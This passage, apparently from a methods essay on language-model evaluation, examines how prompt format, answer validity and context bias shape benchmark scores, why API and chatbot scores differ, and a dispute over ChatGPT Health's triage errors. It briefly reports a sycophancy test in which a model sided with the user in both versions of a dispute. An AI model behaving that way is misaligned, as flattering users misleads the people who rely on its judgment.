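A fifth version of Messing's MMLU prompt shows how much of a prompt component can be compliance. It omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Messing excluded it because it broke the rule that the answer format stay constant. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would raise the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, with no change in the models' knowledge.

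Compliance probably matters in Brittlebench as well. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7% across six multiple-choice tests when the prompt included solved examples and had extra quotation marks around it. Guessing would score roughly 20% to 25%, as would always choosing the same letter if the correct answers are evenly spread. The model most likely scored lower because it often failed to put an answer inside the required tag.

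The causes can also combine, as when a model's response to context makes its output invalid. Romanou and colleagues split some words in the prompts of HumanEval, a programming test, and models copied the broken words into their code. Fragments such as "numbe r" stopped the programs from running.

The two-word model shows why one prompt component can't separate such cases. A model with *v* = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1.39 scores 80% on a balanced test. A new wording could lower this to 60% by reducing *v* to 0.75, by raising β to 2.67 or by reducing γ to 0.41. All three changes add to the prompt component. To tell them apart, the tester has to vary or record more than the prompt:

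| Addition to the design | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Record validity apart from correctness | Changes in *v* from changes in the answer |
| Run every prompt in contexts that favour each answer | Changes in β from changes in γ |
| Put each option in every position | Preferences for a position from preferences for a word |
| Repeat every prompt several times | Prompt effects from random variation |

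The tester can then calculate *v*, β and γ for each prompt and report how much each varies across prompts. With ten prompts, two contexts, two option orders and five repeats, this takes 200 runs per item, which helps explain why researchers rarely do it.

### The same model in a chatbot

Testers mostly reach models through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly, while most people use a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on nine tests, sending identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and running every question five times.

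All seven systems were less accurate in the chatbot than through the API, by an average of 3.4 points. Repeated runs also agreed less often in the chatbot, by 2.1 points. The average correlation between the API and chatbot rankings of the systems was only 0.52. On the bias test BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chatbot (90.8% to 93.9%).

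Invalid answers can explain very little of this, because the scoring program extracted an answer from 99.9% of the responses. Context is a more plausible cause, since chatbots add hidden instructions to the user's message. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by adding publicly circulated versions of these instructions to the API prompts. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chatbot's, but the average accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points (these averages count the size of each gap regardless of which side was ahead, so they exceed 3.4). Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. The circulated instructions may be incomplete or out of date. The companies also don't disclose exactly which model answers in the chatbot, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models.

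The largest gap was on a sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in the chatbot. Each item describes a personal dispute in two versions with the moral roles reversed, and a model fails if it sides with the writer both times. A model that fails has a default that outweighs its response to the story, but we can't tell from the score whether the default grew stronger or the response grew weaker.

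### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A 2026 dispute over medical advice shows how hard it is to trace a failure to its cause after publication. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The tool had to rate how urgently the patient needed care on a scale from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), where C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It chose too low a level in 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Under the prompt, the tool had to answer with a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions.

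Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether these restrictions caused the failures. In their first study, five general-purpose models answered 17 new scenarios. The models chose the right level 70.1% of the time when they received natural patient messages and could answer freely, and 63.6% under the constrained format. On one asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when they could answer freely. In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the format, not the models' capability, drove the failures.

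But the natural condition also removed the system prompt, and some of its messages left out medical measurements. The October 2026 version of the paper adds a second study, with the 60 original descriptions and six models, that holds the medical facts constant:

| Style of the description | Required answer | Right level, all 60 cases | Emergencies given too low a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original restrictions | 81.8% | 17% |
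| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Natural messages with free answers now scored lower than the original prompt, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer support their earlier general claim.

The 50% is hard to interpret. LLM judges converted the free answers into letters, and every answer that scored too low was one they had labeled C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges often chose C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs. They may have been giving the same advice in another form, or the demand for a letter may have made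 them more cautious. The data don't show which, because the letters and the free answers came from separate runs. Clinicians could help by marking the existing free answers on a scale that includes "same day".

Neither format removed the errors. In the first study, about 30% of the answers to natural messages were still wrong, compared with 36% under the constrained format. In the second, most models misjudged the asthma emergency without measurements in every format, and at best 4 of 12 responses recommended the emergency department. The physician who audited the answers didn't accept D as the only defensible level for that patient, so the answer key may be part of the problem. Every format also allowed only one message, although 60% of the free answers made urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

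The original 52% failure rate also rests on a narrow sample. It comes from 64 responses to four descriptions of two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 failures were on asthma. The re-test can't replace it, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health and tested other models.

This dispute affects one of the original findings less. When the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, the tool's recommendations in borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the context but kept the answer format the same, so the format alone can't explain the shift.

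### What a report would have to publish

For a test with two possible answers, the minimum is six counts per format: how often the model gave each answer, and how often it gave an invalid one, in contexts that favour each answer. A report on the lift item might contain these invented counts:

| Guest's city | "elevator" | "lift" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| Chicago | 93 | 2 | 5 |

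The usual score would be (36 + 93)/200, or 64.5%. From the counts, a reader can also calculate that 92.5% of the responses were valid, that β is 2.12 and that γ is 1.72. The model responds to the city, but its default preference for the American word is stronger. For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent is a table of the letters the model chose against the correct letters, with the correct answer placed in every position in turn.

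The report should also include the exact prompt, the sampling settings, the scoring rule and whether the tester used an API or a chatbot. It should include the invalid outputs themselves, since a model may add an explanation more often when it picks "lift", which would distort β. It should give counts for each item as well as the totals, because opposite defaults can cancel out in the totals. To support a claim about the model beyond one format, the tester needs the same counts from a second format and from a reworded version of the first.
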